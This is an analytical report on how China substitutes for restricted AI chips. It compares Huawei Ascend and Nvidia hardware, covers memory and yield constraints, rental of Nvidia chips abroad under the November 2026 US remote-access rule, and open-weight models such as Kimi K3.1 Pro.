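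Large models run on many chips at once, and the chips must exchange results at every step. Suppose a chip calculates for 6 milliseconds and then waits 4 milliseconds for data from the others. Doubling its calculation speed cuts the step from 10 milliseconds to 7, so the chip gets only 43 per cent more done.

Energy use limits how many chips a power connection can support. Software affects how much of the hardware's speed a developer gets. Epoch AI cites a test by SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, in which the same Nvidia system produced 1,920 tokens (words or parts of words) a second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software, CANN, is much less mature than Nvidia's CUDA. In September 2026 Huawei said its AI chips had 5,270 monthly active developers, according to The Indian Express' *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*. Nvidia claims that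 CUDA has millions of developers.

### The H20 in training and inference

The export limit that shaped the H20 did not cover memory. The H20 has 15 per cent of the H200's calculation speed but 83 per cent of its memory bandwidth, so it is a poor substitute in training and can be a good one in inference.

Inference has two stages. In prefill, the chip processes the user's whole question at once. In decode, it produces the answer one token at a time and rereads the model's parameters from memory for each token. For a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters, each token requires about 140 billion operations, or two per parameter. In decode, each token also requires reading 70 gigabytes from memory.

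If the question is 10,000 tokens long, prefill takes an H20 at least 4.7 seconds and an H200 at least 0.7. Once the answer begins, the H200 loses most of its advantage. With a single user, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so the H20 can produce at most 57 tokens a second (4,000 gigabytes a second divided by 70 gigabytes per token) and the H200 at most 69.

Companies save money by serving many users together, because the chip can then read the parameters once for all of them. The H20 reaches the limit of its calculation speed at about 37 users, while the H200 can serve about 200 before it slows down. With 200 users, each would get up to 69 tokens a second from an H200 but only 11 from an H20. This calculation leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip also reads for every token. Long conversations need more bandwidth, which favours the H20.

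Inference has also become a large part of training. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model attempt many problems and adjust it according to how well it did. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) write in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* that most of this computation is inference, which the H20 does well. They imagine Chinese companies using faster Nvidia chips for the original training, H20s for reinforcement learning, and a mix of H20s and Huawei chips to serve users.

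### How many chips would finish the same training run

To compare chips for training, take a run of 4 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than Meta reported for its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024, and suppose the developer wants to finish it in 90 days. No chip works at its peak speed all the time. The share of the peak it achieves is its utilization, which is 40 per cent in this example. Then

chips needed = operations / (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

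An H200 can perform at most about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, or 396 trillion at 40 per cent utilization. Finishing the run in ninety days, or about 7.8 million seconds, therefore takes about 13,000 H200s.

The other speeds in the table also come from published specifications. For the 910C and Blackwell, the speed per chip is the speed of a linked system divided by the number of chips in it, based on figures from Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, and TechRadar's *No Nvidia?*. The power figures include each chip's share of the power used by its server or rack, but not cooling. The assumed values are 0.8 kilowatts for an A100 (Nvidia's best chip of 2020), 1 for an H20, 1.3 for a 910C or an H200, and 1.7 for a Blackwell chip.

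| Chip | Peak speed (trillion 16-bit operations a second) | Chips needed | Power (megawatts) | Electricity over 90 days (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 86,900 | 87 | 188 |
| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 41,200 | 33 | 71 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 781 | 16,500 | 21 | 46 |
| Nvidia H200 | 990 | 13,000 | 17 | 37 |
| Nvidia Blackwell (GB200) | 2,500 | 5,100 | 9 | 19 |

Nvidia began shipping Blackwell's successor, Rubin, in August 2026. At Nvidia's figure of about 4,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the run would take about 3,200 Rubin chips. If each chip draws about 3 kilowatts, including its share of the rack, the chips would need about 10 megawatts of power and use 21 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly the same as the Blackwell fleet. By Epoch AI's figures, Rubin is about 2.6 times as fast as the most powerful Blackwell chip on 4-bit numbers, compared with 1.6 times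 on 16-bit numbers.

On these peak figures, a developer needs only about a quarter more 910Cs than H200s, or a little over three 910Cs to match each Blackwell chip. The H20 has lower peak performance than the six-year-old A100. Even at 100 per cent utilization, which nobody achieves, the run would take about 35,000 H20s.

The 910C fleet uses about 27 gigawatt-hours more electricity than the Blackwell fleet. At an assumed 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $2.2 million, which is little compared with the more than $200 million that 5,100 Blackwell chips would cost at roughly $40,000 each. A developer that can get a 21-megawatt connection therefore has little reason to worry about the 910C's inefficiency.

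### From peak speed to measured speed

The 40 per cent utilization is realistic for Nvidia chips, since Meta reported between 38 and 43 per cent for its Llama run on H100s, which calculate as fast as H200s. It may be too high for Ascend chips. In 2025 Huawei reported about 30 per cent when it trained a large model on about 6,000 Ascend chips. That model used only part of its parameters for each token, a design that makes chips exchange more data, so the comparison is not quite fair to Huawei. At 30 per cent utilization, the run requires about 22,000 910Cs.

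Geopolitical Monitor puts the 910C much lower, at about 40 per cent of an H100, without saying for what kind of work. The peak figures imply 79 per cent. If 40 per cent is right for training, the run needs about 32,500 chips and 42 megawatts. Compared with the peak figures, the measured figures raise the number of 910Cs needed by between a third and almost 100 per cent, and a developer could need more than six to replace each Blackwell chip.

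A larger fleet also breaks down more often. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 chips, or one every three hours. With the same reliability per chip, a fleet of 32,500 would stop about every hour and a half, and the developer would have to restart from the last saved copy of the model each time.

Using more chips can't always make up for their flaws. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) reports that 100 of 103 models Chinese developers created in 2024 were trained on American hardware. This was partly because few Ascend chips were available, but it also means that few developers had learned to work around the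 chips' flaws. Huawei's software should improve as more developers try the chips, because its engineers can learn what to fix from each failed run.

### CloudMatrix 384

Huawei compensates for its weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910Cs so closely that they can work as one large computer. Patel, Nishball and Xie compare it with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack with 72 Blackwell chips. The Huawei system fills 16 racks, 12 with chips and 4 with the switches that connect them. It has more than five times as many chips, each about a third as fast, so in total it calculates about 1.7 times as fast. It also has 3.6 times the memory and 2.1 times the memory bandwidth.

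Huawei's CloudMatrix cluster draws 4.1 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 system, or about 2.5 times as much for each operation. BestHub, citing SemiAnalysis, puts its consumption at close to 500 kilowatts. Some of that power goes into the connections. Nvidia can use copper cables inside a rack, but these work only over short distances. Huawei's racks need optical links, with 6,912 transceivers, or 18 for every chip, to turn electrical signals into light and back. Patel and colleagues rate each transceiver at 400 gigabits a second, while Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives 800. Nvidia announced a similar system with 256 chips in 2022 but never put it into production, because it was too expensive, used too much power and broke down too easily.

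Huawei's larger system may work better for models that need fast connections among several hundred chips. A 910C can send 400 gigabytes a second to the rest of its 384-chip system. A Blackwell chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to the other 71 chips in its rack, but only 100 to chips outside it, according to Epoch AI.

Huawei plans much larger systems, with 8,192 chips due by the end of 2026 and 15,488 a year later. At that size it can't give every chip a full-speed path to every other, so performance will depend on how well the software keeps heavy traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to judge this. According to The Indian Express, Huawei said in September 2026 that it had shipped more than 1,000 linked systems to over 370 customers, but it didn't say how many chips they contained.

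Patel and colleagues don't think the extra electricity use matters much in China, which has added as much generating capacity since 2011 as the entire US grid has. A more serious problem is that making up for lower quality with more chips takes more parts. Huawei needs about 230 chips to match the calculation speed of one Nvidia rack, and together those chips use a little over twice as much high-bandwidth memory as the rack does. That memory is the component China finds hardest to get.

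### How many AI chips China makes

In June 2025 Kessler, of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. Epoch takes some of its data from SemiAnalysis, so the two estimates are not fully independent. Both include chips that Huawei assembled from foreign parts. Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, from TSMC, partly by buying through another company. Kessler may have counted only chips that China could make without foreign parts.

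Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Because the chips differ so much, Epoch also converts them into the number of H100s that would have the same peak speed. On that measure, Huawei would make the equivalent of 880,000 H100s and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would then be less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of Epoch's range. Other Chinese companies add to China's output. Cambricon, for example, planned to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*, but it faces the same shortages of factory capacity and memory.

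Epoch AI breaks down Huawei's 2026 output by the source of the memory. The Ascend 950, Huawei's chip for 2026, comes in two versions with the same calculation speed. The 950PR has slower memory and is meant for prefill. The 950DT has 2.5 times the memory bandwidth and is better suited to decode and training.

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that Chinese firms can make in quantity |
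| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, from stock or smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese high-bandwidth memory |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

Only about a sixth of these chips use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch calls its estimate of smuggling speculative, because it infers the quantity from unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue. The type of memory on the 950PR is also uncertain. Huawei calls it high-bandwidth memory, but Epoch concludes from a photograph and the chip's low bandwidth that it is probably a more ordinary type.

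### Why memory and machines limit the total

Each 910C needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a memory shortage can limit production even when processors are plentiful. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues calculated that Chinese factories could make enough processors for more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026. They expected the leading Chinese memory maker, CXMT, to produce about 2 million stacks, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 of the chips.

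Imports had hidden the problem, because Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory before the American ban on it took full effect. That was enough for about 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung alone sent 7 million stacks in the month between the ban's announcement in December 2024 and the deadline for full compliance. Epoch AI expects this stockpile to run out in 2026.

Patel and colleagues thought Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascend chips in 2026, because they considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei used slower memory anyway, on a chip that does only the part of the job where bandwidth matters least. So it found a partial substitute for high-bandwidth memory too, and Epoch estimates that half of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on the slower kind. The forecast for chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory still looks about right, or even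 a little high.

High-bandwidth memory remains hard to make. According to anonymous sources in The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, only about 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's newest product, HBM3E, met specifications, compared with about 70 per cent at SK Hynix. CXMT would therefore need to start with 2.3 to 3.5 times as much material to get the same usable output. In tests, its chips performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) reported in November that no Chinese company could yet make high-bandwidth memory in volume. If so, Epoch's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese memory may be too high.

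The processors also have a yield problem. A factory prints many dies on each silicon wafer, and a single defect can ruin a die, so large dies fail more often than small ones. If defects fall at random, the share of dies that work is e^(−*ad*), where *a* is the area of the die and *d* is the number of defects per unit of area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip. If 70 per cent of these work, only 12 per cent of 800-square-millimetre dies will work at the same defect rate.

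This helps explain why Huawei's newest chip, the 950, is weaker than its last one, the 910C, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calls an apparent regression. The 910C scores about 12,500 on total processing performance, the measure that the export rules use, and the 950 scores about 8,000. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them from TSMC. The 950 has two of about 400 each, which Huawei expects to get mostly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. At the defect rate in Epoch's example, about 18 per cent of the larger dies would work and 35 per cent of the smaller ones, so Huawei would get about twice as much working silicon from each wafer. A company that wants the most total compute can therefore be right to make a weaker chip.

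SMIC lacks extreme ultraviolet lithography, so it has to print fine circuits in several passes, and it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC's process for Rubin does. SMIC is also slow. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a JP Morgan estimate that a wafer takes about eight months to become a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three at TSMC for similar technology. At that pace, if demand jumped in January, SMIC couldn't deliver extra chips until September.

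The limits on equipment also have gaps. Patel and colleagues point out that Japan and the Netherlands often matched new American controls only six months later, or not at all, and that Chinese companies used these gaps to order years' worth of machines. SMIC can therefore still expand, and they forecast that its capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027.

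### Forecasts for 2027

The supply of memory will probably determine how many AI chips China makes in 2027. SemiAnalysis forecasts, which Epoch AI uses, show CXMT's production of high-bandwidth memory growing from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 55,000 at the end of 2027. Huawei will need that increase. Epoch estimates that about 510,000 of Huawei's chips for 2026 use foreign memory, most of which came from the stockpile that is running out or from earlier smuggling.

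Epoch expects Huawei's compute output to stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. If Huawei could smuggle in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, which would cost more than $40 billion, its output would reach 11 per cent of Nvidia's. These forecasts could be too low. At the end of 2025, AI Frontiers reported that analysts expected Ascend production to fall in 2026 unless Huawei secured new imports of memory. Epoch estimates that production almost doubled instead, mostly because Huawei found a use for slower memory.

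Individual chips should improve sooner than many people expected. AI Frontiers wrote that Huawei wouldn't match the H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei has since moved the launch of its Ascend 960DT forward to the first quarter, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. If the 960DT doubles the 950's speed as planned, it will be about as fast at 8-bit calculations as the H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024.

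The Council on Foreign Relations and Epoch AI both expect the best American chip to be about 17 times as powerful as Huawei's best by 2027, which seems too high. The estimate depends on Nvidia's Rubin Ultra arriving in 2027 with twice Rubin's speed, but Epoch also cites reports that Rubin Ultra's densest racks have been delayed to 2028, and thinks the chip may be hardly faster than Rubin. If Rubin is compared with Huawei's 960 instead, the ratio is about 9. Both ratios are for 4-bit numbers, which make Nvidia's lead look larger. On 16-bit numbers, Nvidia's Blackwell is only about three times as fast as Huawei's 910C.

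### How far numbers can make up for quality

The case for using more chips in place of better ones is strong if a developer wants to train one model of the 2024 size. Training it would take between 16,500 and 32,500 910Cs, at most 5 per cent of those Huawei made in 2025. Geopolitical Monitor argues that Beijing is satisfied with a "good-enough" system as long as it is Chinese, and that China has the electricity to run it. Charlie Chan, a Morgan Stanley analyst quoted in The Straits Times, thinks better packaging, networks and software are narrowing "the effective gap".

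Using more chips to make up for weaker ones works even better for inference. If the 950DT costs $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the B300 provides about 3.4 times as much computing power per dollar but the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Developers seem to have noticed. Bloomberg reports in The Straits Times that leading Chinese companies still train their models largely on Nvidia chips but rely more on domestic chips to run them.

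The approach fails when a run needs nearly as many chips as the total supply. A run a hundred times larger would need about 1.65 million 910Cs even at 40 per cent utilization, about 1.5 times the supply that Epoch's estimates imply for 2025 and 2026 combined. It would need about 510,000 Blackwell chips, less than a tenth of what Nvidia is likely to sell in 2026. A developer also has to compete with other buyers for chips. DeepSeek alone plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs in one data centre, half the number Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

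Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent, and The Standard reports increases of 20 to 50 per cent on chips from Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese makers. Small producers in the dominant-firm model sell more when prices rise, but Huawei and Cambricon can't sell much more until CXMT makes more memory. For now, the higher prices mainly determine which Chinese developers get the chips.

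## Renting restricted chips through the cloud

A Chinese developer that can't get enough good chips at home can rent Nvidia's abroad. The chips stay in a data centre in a country that is allowed to buy them, such as Malaysia. The developer sends its program and training data over the internet, trains the model on the rented chips, and downloads the result. A drone that has to work without a connection needs its own chip, but in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Tan (2026) considers rented compute more than sufficient for training the most advanced models.

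Renting a chip through the cloud is a substitute for owning it, but someone still has to buy the chip from Nvidia. The US government can cut off the data centre, but only if it knows whom the data centre is serving and has the authority to object.

### From the 2009 opinion to the November 2026 rule

Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) reports that the US Bureau of Industry and Security took the position in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that renting out compute was not an export. The Bureau reasoned that the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. In October 2023 it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't say whether that included renting. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and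 Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips. In May 2026 Tan still called the rentals "perfectly legal", even in data centres inside the United States.

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bill would let the Bureau license remote access and punish violations, as the Bureau does with exports. Two Republican and two Democratic senators back a Senate version. The Senate had not passed the bill by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*. If it doesn't do so before this Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud providers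 report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

The Bureau of Industry and Security acted without waiting for the Senate. Its new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to an overseas data centre if it knows that the centre will give Chinese companies access to a large amount of compute. Morrison Foerster puts the limit at 12 million in total processing performance, a measure used for single chips, added up across all the chips involved. That is about 760 of Nvidia's H200s or 333 of its B200s. Data centres that share work count as one.

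| Rental to a Chinese company | Position under US export rules in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Overseas, up to the limit | No licence under the new rule, but the Bureau says an older rule applies if Chinese companies are the main users |
| Overseas, above the limit | Licence required; existing services have 90 days to get one |
| Overseas, only to rank or recommend products or content | No licence if the exporter reports the arrangement |
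| Inside the United States | Not covered |

The Bureau may not have the authority for all of this. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers. Its case is strongest for future shipments, to which Tan thinks it could always have attached conditions. It is weaker for chips already in Malaysia, where nothing crosses a border when the owner takes on a Chinese customer. The Bureau addresses this by treating the change of use as a transfer within the country.

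### How much compute Chinese companies rent

In December 2025 Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, according to Tan. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party cites reports that Alibaba trained its latest Qwen models in South-East Asia, and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through Aolani Cloud. Tan writes that much of the region's new capacity will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it for five to seven years.

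The table compares these deals with the licence limit and with the 2024-size training run used earlier, which takes 4 × 10^25 operations. It assumes that utilization is 40 per cent and that INF Tech's chips were B200s, which can do about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

| Renter | Chips | Multiple of the licence limit | Time to finish the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, Malaysia | 36,000 | 108 | 14 days |
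| Tencent, Japan | 15,000 | 45 | 34 days |
| INF Tech, Indonesia | 2,300 | 7 | 7 months |
| A renter exactly at the limit | 333 | 1 | 4 years |

Tan argues that INF Tech had enough chips to adjust a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. That is true of the newest models, but INF Tech could have trained a 2024-size model within a year. A training run a hundred times larger would take almost four years even on ByteDance's 36,000 chips.

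Estimates of the total are rougher. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts rented compute at about a fifth of the compute available to Chinese companies in November 2026, and a third of what is available in clusters suitable for training the most advanced models. The rented chips are equivalent to about 1.2 million H100s, more than the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. In April, before it changed its model, ChinaTalk had put the rented share of all compute at more than a third. A study by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimated that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs*.

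About 94 per cent of the overseas compute that ChinaTalk could trace to probable Chinese tenants is at three sites in Johor, in southern Malaysia. This concentration should make the rental market easier to police than smuggling, though this kind of tracing will miss tenants who hide behind other companies.

### Whether revocable access counts as control

Supporters of restrictions argue that rental defeats the chip controls because developers need computation and don't care where it happens. Tang and Tran call cloud access "a path of least resistance" for companies that can't buy the chips. Rental also weakens Washington's bargaining position on the chips it licenses. Tan suggests that Beijing can be lukewarm about the H200 partly because Chinese companies can rent better chips.

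The opposing argument is that rental preserves some US control. The United States can do little about a chip once it is in China, but it can monitor a rented chip, influence its price and have it switched off. Developers who rent Nvidia chips also keep writing software for them. Tan thinks Washington may have left the rental market unregulated partly for such reasons.

The claim about price is weak. Tencent's deal comes to $80,000 a chip, about twice the assumed purchase price of a Blackwell chip. But the extra money goes to the provider, which also has to pay for the building and electricity. The US government doesn't set the rent or take a share of it, though it does take a share of H200 sales.

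Cloud providers also didn't have to monitor what customers ran. They technically can, but Tan reports that they generally say they don't. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American providers about foreigners abroad, which is probably why Chinese companies prefer to rent from data centres outside the United States. The new rule requires exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers, including who owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't answer, the exporter can't simply proceed with the sale. These checks show who the customer is, or claims to be, but not what it is running. A developer can still rent through shell companies or split its work among several data centres. ChinaTalk notes that US authorities are criminally investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore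 cloud company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

Withdrawing rented chips can hurt Chinese developers. In early November Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials expressed concern, according to ChinaTalk. Later that month Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the new rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably affect the training of its next models. If ChinaTalk is right that Chinese developers rent a third of their compute, losing that third would lengthen a 90-day training programme to 135 days.

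But the US government took about three years from the start of the rental boom to act, and the rule then gave existing services another 90 days. Tencent's 15,000 chips in Japan could finish the 2024-size training run twice in those 90 days. The Bureau warns data centres of "future export restrictions" if they continue without a licence, but these would matter less to an operator that already has all the chips it needs than to one that wants to buy more.

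ChinaTalk estimates that every 10 percentage points of rented compute the rule stops will delay China's supply of advanced compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028. The six-month delay in its headline therefore requires the rule to stop roughly half of rented compute. ChinaTalk expects the gap between the two countries' models to be narrower than the delay in compute, because Chinese developers can learn from American ones.

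Ending a rental also doesn't take back a model the customer has already trained. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a 1,000-gigabyte file, which takes a little over two hours to download at 1 gigabit a second. The customer can then run it on Chinese chips. The new rule covers middlemen who rent chips to train models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), but nobody can recall a model that a middleman has already delivered.

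The power to withdraw access is therefore least useful for training, where renters depend most on that access. For inference, a company needs compute every day, so a cut-off would take effect at once, but Chinese chips are a fairly good substitute. Chinese chips are a worse substitute for training, but a developer needs the rented chips for only weeks or months. After that, the United States can't take away the capability the developer has gained and has power only over the next model. This is still a form of control, and it suits a government that wants delay or leverage, because developers keep training new models.

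Tan warns that the United States can use this leverage only once, because cutting off access would push China to build its own chips faster. That seems too strong, since the Bureau reviews licence applications case by case and can approve some and refuse others later. Each refusal would still give Chinese companies another reason to stop relying on rented chips.

### Objections to regulating rental

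Nvidia has said it won't sell to companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers, according to ABP Live. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the rule as requiring at least 51 per cent of revenue to come from outside China. Cloud providers expect it to hurt them, and data-centre operators stand to lose a lot of business. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer, probably ByteDance.

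Nvidia can probably sell those chips elsewhere. The Select Committee notes that memory and packaging are so scarce that every chip made for China takes parts from American buyers. Nvidia's ability to sell elsewhere doesn't help an operator that built a data centre for ByteDance. Meeting Nvidia's condition also doesn't make a rental legal, because the Bureau's limit is an absolute amount. A data centre with 100,000 B200s that rented a tenth of them to Chinese companies would easily meet Nvidia's condition but exceed the Bureau's limit thirtyfold.

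Another objection is that customers will move elsewhere. Tan reports a concern that the cost of checking customers could push foreign data centres towards Chinese chips, but adds that Chinese suppliers have few to export. The more immediate alternative is a data centre in the United States, which the new rule doesn't cover. The Remote Access Security Act would close that gap. Until then, Chinese companies that switched to data centres in Virginia would keep their access to compute, but American agencies could watch them more easily.

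Foreign governments may resent American rules about who can use data centres on their soil. Washington doesn't need Malaysia's consent to refuse chips to a Malaysian company, but it would benefit from Malaysian help in finding out who uses them. The Bureau has instead threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or tighter controls on chips. China has promised "necessary measures" in response to the rule, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Given what happened with rare earths in 2025, retaliation is a serious risk.

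The last objection is privacy, since cloud customers don't want providers looking at their data. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) also warns that existing contracts may not entitle operators to the customer information they now need. One reply is to regulate by who the customer is and how much compute they rent. Tan suggests auditing customers only when they rent more than a set amount, which a provider can measure without reading anyone's files.

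That reply doesn't work for the exemption for recommendation systems, which depends on what the chips are doing. ByteDance owns TikTok, so it has an obvious use for such systems. ChinaTalk quotes the export-control specialist Chris McGuire's warning that a broad reading could create "a loophole you can drive a Mack truck through". A data centre operator can count the chips ByteDance uses, but somebody has to inspect what the chips are running to confirm that they are only used to recommend videos.

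## Open-weight models and cheaper methods as substitutes for compute

A developer that can't buy or rent enough chips to train a model can download one that somebody else has trained. On 4 November 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and anyone with enough storage can now copy them for free. Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computation, and therefore fewer chips.

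### What a download saves

A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time somebody uses it. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter and inference about two. Once a model has processed about three times as many tokens in use as it was trained on, inference has therefore taken as much compute as training.

DeepSeek trained V3, released in December 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, so training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, which matches Epoch AI's figure. Suppose a company downloads V3 and serves it to a million people a day for a year.

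| Tokens per person per day | Operations in a year | Compared with training |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (ordinary chat) | 2.7 × 10^23 | 8 per cent |
| 120,000 | 3.2 × 10^24 | About the same |
| 1,000,000 (heavy use of coding agents) | 2.7 × 10^25 | 8 times as much |

Coding agents use so many tokens because they may reread thousands of lines at every step, though a provider can store and reuse some of that work. At an assumed utilization of 10 per cent, the chat service would need about 90 Nvidia H200s running all year, and the coding service about 8,700. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 chips in less than two months. Downloading the model therefore saves the chat company most of its compute, but the coding company still needs more chips every year than DeepSeek used for training.

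*China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the model's weights let other companies serve it on their own chips.

Running even a single copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes good hardware. According to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*, the model's file is about 1.56 terabytes and running it requires a server with around eight Nvidia GPUs. Eight H200s have only 1.13 terabytes of memory, so the server would need newer GPUs, such as Nvidia's B300. Huawei says its Ascend chips could run the model from the first day.

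It also matters who trained the model. If Alibaba downloads a Moonshot model, it saves a training run, but a Chinese company still had to find the chips for that run. For China as a whole, an open-weight model replaces training compute only if foreigners trained it, and the strongest open-weight models are now Chinese. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which Chinese companies can download, in the same week as its closed model GPT-5. The open model scored nine points lower on Epoch's index. A country that trains no large models of its own gains much more from open-weight models. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) cites figures from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, that put Chinese models at 41 per cent of its downloads over the previous year.

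### How far open models trail closed ones

In early December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. It scored 47, while the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Kimi's main open rivals are GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

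Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. It compared them using its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was clearly better. This test is generous to open models because it treats one as level with a closed model if it comes out ahead in at least 5 per cent of statistical resamples. If the open model's actual score must be higher, the lag is six months.

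The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch's counting method makes the lag look shorter than that. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5 (August 2025) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). It was five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro's release, but more than eight counting from GPT-5's.

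The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in July 2026, but only for cyber skills. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test:

- **Narrow tasks:** 70 separate problems, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February.
- **Cyber ranges:** simulated networks that a model has to break into without help. The main one takes 32 steps, which AISI thinks would occupy a human expert for about 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

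In 2025 AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months, so open models had been catching up. They were also cheaper. At advertised prices, a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far.

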